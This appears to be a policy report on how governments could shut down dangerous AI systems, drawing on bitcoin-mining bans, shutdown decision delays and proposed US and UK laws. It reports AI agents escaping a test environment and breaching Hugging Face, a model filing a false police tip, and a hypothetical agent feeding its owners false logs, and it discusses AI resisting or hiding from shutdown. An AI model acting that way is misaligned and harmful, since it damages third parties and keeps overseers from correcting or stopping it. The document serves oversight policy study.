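Later that month, the state-run grid operator, Kegoc, also cut off miners' electricity from January 24 to 31, a spokeswoman confirmed in Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* (2022). A major power line still failed a day after the cut began, and millions of people in three countries lost electricity.

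The authorities then searched for unregistered mines. By mid-March they had closed 106, of which 51 used undeclared or stolen electricity. Estecahandy describes where miners hid. Two greenhouse businesses sold spare electricity to undeclared miners. The operators of a mine in a former textile factory bribed utility employees and paid a reduced tariff meant for clothing manufacturers. A student at a party in Almaty found two rooms of a flat full of running mining machines.

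Registration sometimes left compliant miners worse off. One owner of several small mines had declared them and paid the required taxes in 2021. When police and utility staff came to shut her down, an officer told her they had found her only because she had registered. Undeclared mines that she knew of kept running. A government that plans to use a register for shutdowns needs to make sure honest operators don't fare worse than those who don't register.

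### Mining in China in 2025 and 2026

More than four years after the ban, China was still the world's third-largest mining country. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put its share at 14.1% in late 2025, or about 145 EH/s. These estimates combine mining-pool data with data on machine sales and software use, so they are not directly comparable with the Cambridge series. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that industry sources place much of the mining in Xinjiang, a huge, thinly populated region with plenty of energy.

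In December 2025, officials inspected Bitcoin mines in Xinjiang. The head of a Chinese chip company wrote that the world's hash rate had dropped by 100 EH/s in a day and that at least 400,000 machines had shut down. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) reports a similar figure from industry sources.

TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked this against the rates that individual pools reported. The largest declines, about 200 EH/s in total, were in two pools that mainly serve North America, where a cold snap had led miners to cut their power use. Pools with Chinese origins lost around 100 EH/s, but these also have members in many countries. Within days only one large pool was still clearly down, by about 20 EH/s. Some miners in Xinjiang may also have switched off for the weekend and restarted after inspectors left. Estimates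 of the effect differed fivefold, even though there is a public measure of the network's total hash rate.

*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that China's rate had fallen to about 115 EH/s by the third quarter of 2026, or 12.2% of the world total. It attributes the decline to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. The rate is still well above the 79 EH/s of January 2021, when mining was legal, but the number of machines has probably fallen. The December claim implies that each machine makes about 250 trillion guesses per second, while new machines in 2021 made about 100 trillion. At those speeds, 115 EH/s takes 460,000 machines, and 79 EH/s took at least 790,000. Better hardware can undo a ban's effect on total computing even if the ban permanently removes many machines, and AI chips are also improving quickly.

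### How far the comparison with AI holds

Large AI compute clusters are much harder to move and hide than bitcoin mines. Each mining machine works alone, so an owner can spread a thousand of them over a hundred flats and lose almost no performance. The accelerators in a training run constantly exchange results, so they usually have to share a site with heavy-duty power and cooling. Frances (2026), in *Mining Faces AI Competition*, cites estimates that infrastructure costs $0.7–1 million per megawatt for mining and $8–15 million for AI. By these estimates, replacing the infrastructure of a closed 100-megawatt site would cost a miner at most $100 million and an AI company at least $800 million.

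Mining also tolerates interruptions, so miners can use leftover or unreliable power in remote places. Many AI workloads need nearly continuous power, so they can't be hidden in some of the places miners use. Shutting them down is also more disruptive, because customers lose a service they depend on, while a miner who is offline for a week mainly loses a week's income.

These differences matter most for training. Serving a model is more like mining, because each copy can run alone. If miners restored half of China's mining within seven months, despite the government's extensive police powers and control of the grid, developers could evade a ban on serving just as widely. They might do so faster, because Chinese miners had to send their machines abroad by truck or ship, while a developer can send model weights over the internet to accelerators already running elsewhere.

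The economic incentive to resume would be similar, though less automatic, because no rule fixes the world's total spending on AI. If one country closed its data centres, customers would look for other suppliers, and prices would probably rise until someone built more capacity. China could accept this kind of displacement because it wanted mining off its own territory. A government that regards an AI system as dangerous wherever it runs would gain much less from moving it across a border.

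AI also has no equivalent of the public hash rate. Miners have to publish their blocks to get paid, so anyone could see within days that China's power cuts were working, but a developer can train a model for months without publishing anything. A hidden cluster would also be missing from the totals officials used to judge their ban.

Finally, AI companies have more political weight than miners ever had. China's leaders saw mining as a financial risk and a waste of energy, and its main defenders were local officials who wanted the revenue. In Kazakhstan, some mines owned by people close to the former president closed in 2022, but only after his allies had lost power. Venezuela reaffirmed a complete ban in May 2026 while its estimated hash rate was rising. Philpot explains that the state runs most of the country's mines and directs its crackdown at private ones. Governments that want AI for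 their own economies and armies would have at least as much reason to make exceptions. Central Banking's *China abandons cryptocurrencies under the PBoC (this time it’s for real)* reports that China planned to compensate its provinces for the lost mining revenue by building new data centres.

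## Deciding to shut down: detection, cost and delay

Carrying out a shutdown can take less time than deciding to order one. Sichuan's bitcoin mines lost power about two days after the province ordered them to close, but China's central government had discouraged mining for years before deciding to stop it. In an AI emergency, officials might spend most of their time detecting the problem, identifying the system responsible and deciding whether stopping it is worth the disruption.

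### Five parts of the delay

The time between the start of a dangerous activity and its end has five parts:

total delay = detection + attribution + decision + order + execution

First, someone has to notice a problem (detection), and investigators have to work out which system is causing it and who runs that system (attribution). People with the necessary authority then have to decide what to do, someone has to get an order to whoever can carry it out, and the recipient has to act on it.

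Speeding up a stage that is already short does little to reduce the total delay. If it takes two weeks to notice a problem and two hours to switch off the machines, an instant switch saves two hours out of 338. Stages can also overlap or be done in advance. A company can disconnect a suspicious machine before it knows what the machine has done, and a government can draft its orders years before it needs them.

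### How long two incidents went unnoticed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got out of their test environment on July 8 and compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI received an alert on July 19 and linked its agents to the breach the next day. The alert came eleven days after the agents got out and six days after the intrusion ended, so even an instant shutdown at that point could not have prevented the breach.

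*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a test in progress but judged that they didn't need to stop the test. The failure was in that decision, since detection and attribution had both worked that day, two weeks before the breach.

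Hugging Face's own monitoring flagged the attack, and the company disclosed it on July 16. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face already knew the attackers were autonomous AI agents, but not whose they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies didn't realise they were investigating the same incident until they compared evidence on July 20. A government office that received reports from both might have made the connection sooner.

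OpenAI then needed several days to stop the models, even though it was willing to and controlled the machines they ran on. This was still less time than detection had taken. The company reported that it had shut down the whole model family by July 23, ended all training and inference of the main model on July 25, and found and stopped one more version on July 29.

The other incident did no damage and took much longer to come to light. On July 18, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7, according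 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police found the tip only then, marked as spam in the website's records. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Other problems at Anthropic went unnoticed for weeks or months. A letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar concerns three security incidents, the earliest of which happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own trouble, so that disclosure probably led it to find the incidents. In a case of human misuse, contractors used Anthropic's models without authorisation for several weeks until an outsider tipped the company off. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran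 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

These examples don't show how long detection typically takes, because they leave out incidents nobody has noticed yet and so make detection look faster than it is. But serious damage attracts attention. Hugging Face noticed an intruder within days, while a false tip in a spam folder gave nobody a reason to investigate. Detection would probably be slowest for a system that does nothing conspicuous until it has become hard to stop.

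### A simulated National Security Council

Once officials know about an attack, they may still disagree about what it is. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run at RAND to find out what a US government would want to know and do if AI agents attacked the country. There were four two-hour sessions from spring 2025, each with different participants. They played the senior officials who advise the president on the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

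In the first round, the participants learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, investigators had established that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Their motives were unknown, and they did not communicate.

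Attribution mattered so much because each suspect called for a different response:

- **China:** participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists:** they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- **A rogue AI agent:** they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks before the agent could spread further.

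The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. A wrong guess would have wasted time and could also have started a conflict with the country whose help the US needed most.

Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. So a government may not need to establish fully who launched an attack and why before it disconnects a suspect data centre, but it does need to know which data centre to disconnect.

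Much of the disagreement was about how drastic the response should be. In all four sessions, participants doubted that the US could shut down vehicles, robots and control systems on a large scale, and asked for ways to stop only the riskiest. They had no list of what to unplug first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. Ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In the two sessions that discussed the public's role, some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery, and participants reached no consensus in either session.

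The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of how long they would take. Its designers decided in advance that attribution would take a week and that the AI would already have spread worldwide. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

A later series of exercises shows how the decision itself can cause delay. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France act as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's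 own assessment of the risk. Their government had publicly backed and funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure and accepting political and economic damage.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A threshold needs some way of comparing the danger with the disruption. The simplest rule is to order a shutdown when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the harm will happen without a shutdown, *H* is the amount of harm that a shutdown would avert, and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. Dividing both sides by *H* gives the threshold: officials should act once *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

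All figures in the following example are invented. An AI system might cause $200 billion of damage, and a five-day shutdown would prevent all of it. The left column describes a country that uses the system a little, and the right column describes the same country after it has become dependent on the system.

| Invented figures | Light dependence | Heavy dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cost to hospitals | $0.2 billion | $2 billion |
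| Daily cost to finance | $0.8 billion | $3 billion |
| Daily cost to software companies and their customers | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Cost of a five-day shutdown (*C*) | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Harm averted (*H*) | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Threshold (*C*/*H*) | 5% | 20% |

Suppose officials put the probability of harm at 10%. The expected harm is then $20 billion in both columns. With light dependence, this is twice the cost of a shutdown, so under the rule they should order one. With heavy dependence, it is half the cost, so they should leave the system running, even though it is just as dangerous.

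A shutdown does more harm once people can no longer work without AI. A hospital that uses AI to check its doctors' readings of scans can manage without it for a week. If the hospital has come to rely on AI and employs fewer doctors to read scans, patients will wait for diagnoses. A bank that relies on AI to detect fraud would have to delay payments or let them through unchecked. A software company may have too few engineers who understand its AI-written code to fix a fault, which could affect all its customers.

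The people responding to the emergency may also need AI. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In every RAND session, some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI. Halting all large-scale AI computing could leave investigators without their best tools, much as the Afghan government lost the use of its own telephones when it shut down the country's networks.

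Delay also raises the threshold, because a shutdown can't avert harm that has already happened. If the $200 billion of damage builds up evenly over ten days and the shutdown takes effect halfway through, it averts only $100 billion, so the threshold doubles to 10% with light dependence and 40% with heavy dependence. Copies of the model that keep running elsewhere also raise the threshold, because they reduce the harm a shutdown averts.

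The rule leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which officials often have good reason to prefer. Suppose dependence is light, the risk is 10% and the damage would be $20 billion a day. If a test will show by tomorrow whether the danger is real, waiting for it costs $2 billion on average (10% of $20 billion). It also gives the government a 90% chance of avoiding a needless $10 billion shutdown, which is worth $9 billion, so waiting is clearly better. But if the result is inconclusive, officials can make the same argument the next morning, and they may keep postponing the decision until most of the damage is done. Waiting is also much more dangerous if the system can spread during the delay.

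Officials also have a personal reason to hesitate. If they always act at a 10% risk and their estimates are right, nine out of ten shutdowns will interrupt a system that would have done no harm. The public will see the cancelled operations and late payments but not any disaster a shutdown prevented. There is also no long record of similar events from which to estimate *p*, so two honest advisers could easily give figures on opposite sides of the threshold.

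Backups are one way to lower the threshold again. The RAND participants wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care that would still work if the main ones were compromised. If such backups cut the cost of a shutdown under heavy dependence from $40 billion to $10 billion, the threshold would fall from 20% to 5%. Governments and companies would have to pay for them in advance, and staff would need to practice using them regularly.

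### Misuse and false security

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes giving the US government the power to order AI shutdowns. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a mandatory kill switch for information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and raises concerns about free speech. Similar worries helped defeat a proposal for an "internet kill switch" in 2010. Critics of that proposal also feared that central control would create a single point of failure.

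The internet shutdowns during protests in Egypt and Iran support the objection that governments could abuse shutdown powers. A shutdown order to one AI developer would cut off much less than a national internet shutdown does, but a government could still use it to punish a company it disliked or to block a service that many people rely on for information.

Thierer also expects that a legal requirement would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the law requires instead of competing to be safer. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face breach partly supports this. OpenAI could have stopped its own tests at any time, and a law requiring it to have a switch would not have made anyone notice the problem sooner. However, this shows only that a switch is not enough,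 because people who notice a dangerous system still need a way to stop it.

Supporters of the power reply that the government will intervene in an emergency anyway, and will do it worse if rules are not already in place. Ted Lieu, the Democratic congressman who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, gives an example in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026). For the order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, the Commerce Department had to use an export law that was not designed for the purpose and gave it no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

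Lieu answers the fear of excessive force with a graduated response, in which the government restricts a system first and shuts it down only if nothing less will do. The decision rule shows why this could also reduce delay. If slowing the system down in the invented country with light dependence costs $2.5 billion and averts half the harm, or $100 billion, this restriction is worthwhile at any risk above 2.5%, while a full shutdown becomes the better choice only above 7.5%. Officials who suspect a 4% risk could then restrict the system instead of waiting for more evidence. The danger is that they choose the restriction because it is easier to defend, and don't move to a shutdown once the risk passes 7.5%.

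Courts are the main safeguard against misuse. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let a company ask for reconsideration of an order within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the order would stay in force while the government reconsidered it. The bill's requirement to report incidents within 15 days only partly addresses the worry about false security, because the 15 days start when the company becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after it discovered the false tip, and a 15-day limit would not have shortened the 72 days before the discovery.

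Drills address a false sense of security more directly, since they can reveal that a switch doesn't work or that nobody knows who may use it. They also give officials practice in making the decision, which helped air traffic controllers act so quickly in 2001. Most drills would begin with a message announcing the emergency, so they would measure every part of the delay except detection. To measure detection, a developer could stage a harmless incident without telling its monitoring staff and count the days until somebody reported it.

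## Legal power to order a shutdown

Officials need a law that lets them order an AI system shut down. Without one, a company can refuse, or it can obey and then ask a judge to cancel the order. Most existing laws cover only one part of what keeps the system running: the model, the building it runs in, the network or the power line. In the United States, the powers designed for AI shutdowns are still proposals.

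### Federal powers that already exist in the United States

Congress has considered several proposals for suspending or shutting down dangerous AI systems, but Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none has become law. To order a shutdown, federal officials would have to use a power that Congress created for trade, war or electricity shortages.

| Law | What it reaches | When officials can use it | Main gap |
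|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Foreigners' access to a technology | To protect national security or foreign policy | Americans can keep using the model |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Radio stations and wire networks | National emergency for radio, war or a threat of war for wires | The accelerators keep running |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Transactions and property with a foreign interest | National emergency with a largely foreign source | A US company running its own model at home |
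| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Power plants and grid connections | Electricity shortage or similar emergency | It exists to supply power, not to cut it off |

Export controls are the quickest of these to use. The Commerce Department can write to a single company and require a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a general rule. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so an export order can depend on users' nationality, as did the one that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Companies have little chance of overturning such orders, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review.

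Under such an order, a company could keep serving Americans if it checked its users' passports. Export law also gives the department no clear way to end a training run inside the United States, or to make a developer switch off a copy of a model that only its American staff use. Published technology is generally exempt, so the department can't use export law to restrict most open-weight models.

Section 706 of the Communications Act gives the president power over communications networks. The president can close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, but to close facilities for "wire communication", which includes cables, the president must proclaim that there is a war or a threat of war. Data centres send nearly all their traffic through cables, so the stricter condition would usually apply. In RAND's simulated National Security Council, participants who blamed China for the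 attack could probably have used this power. Those who blamed a rogue AI agent most wanted to lock down networks, but they would have had a much weaker legal case.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. These powers could be used against a foreign AI company, or to stop an American cloud company from renting machines to certain foreign customers, but they are poorly suited to dealing with an American developer whose model is malfunctioning.

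The act also exempts the exchange of information, such as films and publications. In 2020, federal judges blocked President Trump's orders against the video app TikTok, partly because of that exemption. A chatbot company could make a similar argument about its model's answers. Congress later passed a law aimed at apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A shutdown order would probably also have a better chance in court if Congress had passed a law authorizing such orders.

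### Emergency powers over electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act looks more promising at first because it lets the Department of Energy act very quickly. According to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, the department can issue an order without notice or a hearing, and companies that comply are protected from liability even if a court later cancels the order.

The difficulty is that the measures the department can order all help supply electricity. The statute permits "temporary connections of facilities", as quoted in Mondaq's *DOE Orders On Availability Of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged In Court*, and the generation, delivery, interchange and transmission of electricity. The department issued 43 orders and extensions between May 2025 and early April 2026. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) divides them into those that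 kept old power plants open and those that let generators exceed their normal limits. Disconnecting a customer because of what it does with its electricity would be a new use of the law.

It would also need the right kind of emergency. The statute lists shortages, sudden rises in demand and "other causes", which a government lawyer might stretch to cover a dangerous AI system. The department's regulations are narrower and refer to an unexpectedly inadequate supply of electricity. In 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open, holding that section 202(c) is a last resort for immediate threats to the grid (Benesch, *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority*, 2026). An AI system that draws its usual amount of power does not pose that kind of threat.

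In an electricity shortage, the department can move data centres off the grid. Before a winter storm in January 2026, it authorised the Texas grid operator to have data centres and other large sites run their backup generators. This was meant to free electricity for other customers while the sites kept operating.

Another part of the same act, section 215A, fits some AI emergencies better. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, such as an imminent cyberattack on the grid, the energy secretary can order the owners, operators and users of critical grid equipment to take protective measures for 15 days at a time. If an AI system were attacking the grid, the secretary could plausibly order a utility to disconnect the data centre running it. This power would not apply to an attack on hospitals or banks.

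### Why a lawful power cut would be slow

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough. They base this on a scenario in which no obvious person can stop the system. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a colocation building. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It collects payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs, so nothing looks wrong. The original developer has no control over the agent or its hardware.

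Once officials had found the building, they would need a legal basis for cutting its power. This is harder because states, not the federal government, regulate electricity sales to most customers. A utility normally has a duty to serve its customers and can disconnect them only for certain reasons, such as unpaid bills or a safety hazard. If it cut off a paying customer at a governor's informal request, it would risk a lawsuit. Even if the utility agreed, cutting the power might not stop the AI agent, because data centres have their own backup power.

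Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. Courts can sometimes move fast, because a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order for up to 14 days without hearing the other side. In April 2011, the Justice Department obtained one against Coreflood, a network of computers that criminals had infected with a virus. The order allowed the government to replace the criminals' control servers and send the infected machines a command to stop the virus. Within about ten days, signals from infected machines in the United States had fallen by almost 90%.

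A judge can also approve a warrant by telephone, and investigators can then seize computers used in a crime. But in the white paper's scenario there may not have been a crime, because the firm doesn't know what its AI agent is doing and software cannot legally have criminal intent. A hospital could sue over the break-in without proving a crime, but it would have to know whom to sue.

Regulators can make many of the practical arrangements for a shutdown in advance. In May 2026, the Texas utility regulator approved a 760-megawatt data centre beside a gas plant, on the condition that it can reduce its use of grid power or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from the grid operator. McEntush (2026), in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*, reports that the regulator applied the same rule to two other data centres and required one of them to be able to shed its entire load. These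 sites will therefore have a contact, a deadline and the necessary equipment. But the rule is meant to protect the grid, and a data centre can usually comply by starting its generators, without stopping its computing. A law that allowed the same call in an AI emergency, and required the computing to stop, would provide much of the missing legal authority.

Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at risk. The law matters most in smaller emergencies, when a utility or cloud company still expects to defend its actions in court later.

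### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would create a legal power over AI models. It would cover a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The company would also have to offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

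The first threshold is in dollars, so the amount of computing needed to reach it changes with prices. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If the price halves, a developer can use twice as much computing before the law applies, and better algorithms will let it train a more capable model with that amount. The secretary of homeland security would have to update the definitions every year, which could correct for these changes.

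The text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds of "covered incident" that would allow an emergency order:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
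- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires damage, so an official could act against a system that had disabled its monitoring but had not yet hurt anyone. The fourth is also broad, because AI systems often pursue unintended goals in minor ways, and this gives some support to Adam Thierer's worry about abuse. The main protection is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

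The proposed law excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would not necessarily have applied to the Hugging Face breach, as Anadolu Agency points out. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) also notes that the breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that an agent attacking another company has left the test, but the attack would continue during the dispute.

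Before a full shutdown, a company might slow the model down, give it less computing power, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version. The homeland security secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to take such steps when there is evidence of a credible risk. But the secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident had already occurred.

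The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself, since the government would have no direct access to its servers. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model weights and activity records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had finished. Officials could check compliance through audits or inspections. Investigators need the weights to find out what went wrong, but keeping them also means someone could restart the model later.

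If a company asks for reconsideration, the secretary has five days to answer, or the request fails. The fine for ignoring an order could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. A company that barely qualifies earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the fine would be around 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, and a company in a commercial race might find that worth paying for a few days. The government could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, and defying a court is much riskier.

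The bill would not help much in the white paper's scenario. The mid-sized firm may not qualify, because it may earn too little or use the agent only for its own business. The developer probably does qualify but cannot switch off the customer's copy. The bill does not authorize anyone to order the building's owner to turn off the machines, or to make internet carriers and utilities disconnect the building. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals in general concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

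### The other bills in Congress

On September 16, 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single senator can block. The bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, so the bill's failure is weak evidence of how a majority of senators would vote. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

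Two broader proposals followed in late autumn. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined their SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a discussion draft came soon afterwards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bill with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

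The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before a company used them internally. This could close a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers only technology that a company already offers to others. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing and other resources it uses to develop them. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

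The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues see as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Under an approval rule, a regulator can easily stop a release by withholding permission. The rule is much less useful against a model that passes its tests but starts to misbehave six months later, unless the regulator can also withdraw approval quickly. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

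The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. In the new Congress, Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more House members to override him.

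A veto is quite possible. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry and prefers "self-policing". In September, he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord that relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. A company that has only made a voluntary promise can still refuse to shut its model down.

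### California

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have needed a way to carry out a "full shutdown." The bill's definition of that term covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it left out stolen copies and most copies held by customers.

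Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, SB 1047 would also have required companies renting out very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a covered model. In the white paper's scenario, the authorities could have turned to the cluster company when the agent's owner noticed nothing, provided the agent used enough computing. No state official could have ordered a shutdown directly under the bill. The attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

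Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports can alert the state to an emergency, but the law doesn't let the state order a shutdown. New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

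Newsom returned to the idea of an emergency stop in September 2026, in the executive order that set up his expert panel. A governor can tell state agencies to study an emergency stop, but requiring developers to install one would normally take a new law, so the panel matters mainly for its influence on the legislature.

### Britain's last-resort amendments

British ministers have broad emergency powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or the country's security. The regulations can ban specified activities and allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, so they could plausibly be used to close a data centre. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days of receiving them. The government did not use this power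 even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new act of Parliament.

Alex Sobel MP proposed amendment NC12, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would create a specific power that data centres would have to prepare for. Eleven other MPs supported it, including Labour and Conservative members, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent.

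Sobel's clause would allow regulations that let the secretary of state shut down a data centre or an AI system that it uses or deploys. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise of an important network or information system, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

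Operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, provide secure communication channels and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. If officials suspected such an offence, they could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. After any shutdown order, the secretary of state would have seven days to report to Parliament. If officials closed a site, its operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation. A data centre would have to complete a review before reopening.

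These preparations would address several weaknesses that earlier emergencies exposed. A secure channel could have helped the FAA and the US military on September 11, and exercises would show whether a data centre's staff could carry out an order. The power still has a large gap, because it applies only when a network or information system has been compromised, so it might not cover a model that was teaching people to make a biological weapon. Ministers would also have to write detailed regulations before they could use Sobel's clause.

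The bill reached the House of Lords without the clause, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version there. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated August 14, contains the text. The revised clause would also cover AI systems offered to large numbers of people in Britain or to essential services, and their providers would have the same duties as data-centre operators. It could apply to a company that serves British users from machines abroad, although officials could not enter a building in another country to turn those machines off. Breaking the rules could lead to two years in prison.

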